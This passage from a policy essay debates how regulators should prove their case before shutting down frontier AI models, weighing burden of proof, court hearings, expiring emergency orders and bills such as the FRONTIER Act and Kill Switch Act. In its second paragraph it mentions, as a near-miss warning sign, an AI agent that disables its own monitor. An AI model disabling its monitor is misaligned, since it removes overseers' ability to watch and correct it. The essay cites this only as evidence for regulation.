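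The developer also holds most of the evidence. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations argued that neither lawmakers nor the public have meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do (ARI, 2026). If a regulator had to prove its case with the developer's own records, the developer could protect itself by testing or disclosing less. This is a good reason to shift the burden of proof to the developer once a regulator has found a specific warning sign.

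Near misses can supply such signs. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, three of the four events that the FRONTIER Act treats as critical safety incidents involve no harm. The post criticizes the bill for letting the government see a great deal but act only on large events. An agent that disables its monitor and does nothing else has hurt nobody, but it has shown that the monitor can't be relied on next time.

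### The case for court-tested proof

No official can estimate probabilities precisely enough to apply a threshold of 0.25%, and an official who can choose how large a catastrophe to assume can justify stopping any capable model. Anthropic made a similar objection in June, when it warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic has its own reasons to avoid recalls, but the objection is still valid.

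A hearing exposes weak evidence because someone with an interest in challenging it gets to examine it. In front of a judge, the Commerce Department would have had to answer the claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. It might have had a good answer, which would have made its order far more convincing to the hospitals and companies that lost service.

Courts also protect against orders with some other motive. On 26 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Eleven weeks later, another department shut down Anthropic's best models without written reasons. Nothing public shows that the two events are connected, but the government's secrecy made that suspicion hard to dismiss.

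Judges issued the Pricewert and Waledac orders within days, using files that investigators had already prepared. A regulator who learns of a new danger on Friday evening will have no such files, so the usual objection that courts are too slow may still apply.

The arguments for early action justify a short shutdown on limited evidence, provided someone outside the regulator can check at least one fact, but they do not justify a 19-day shutdown on verbal evidence. By the second week, the regulator has had time to write down its evidence and let the developer respond. An emergency order could expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it, and the government could be required to prove more at each renewal. The Kill Switch Act allows a fast first order, but its orders have no expiry date, and the official who issues an order also decides the first appeal.
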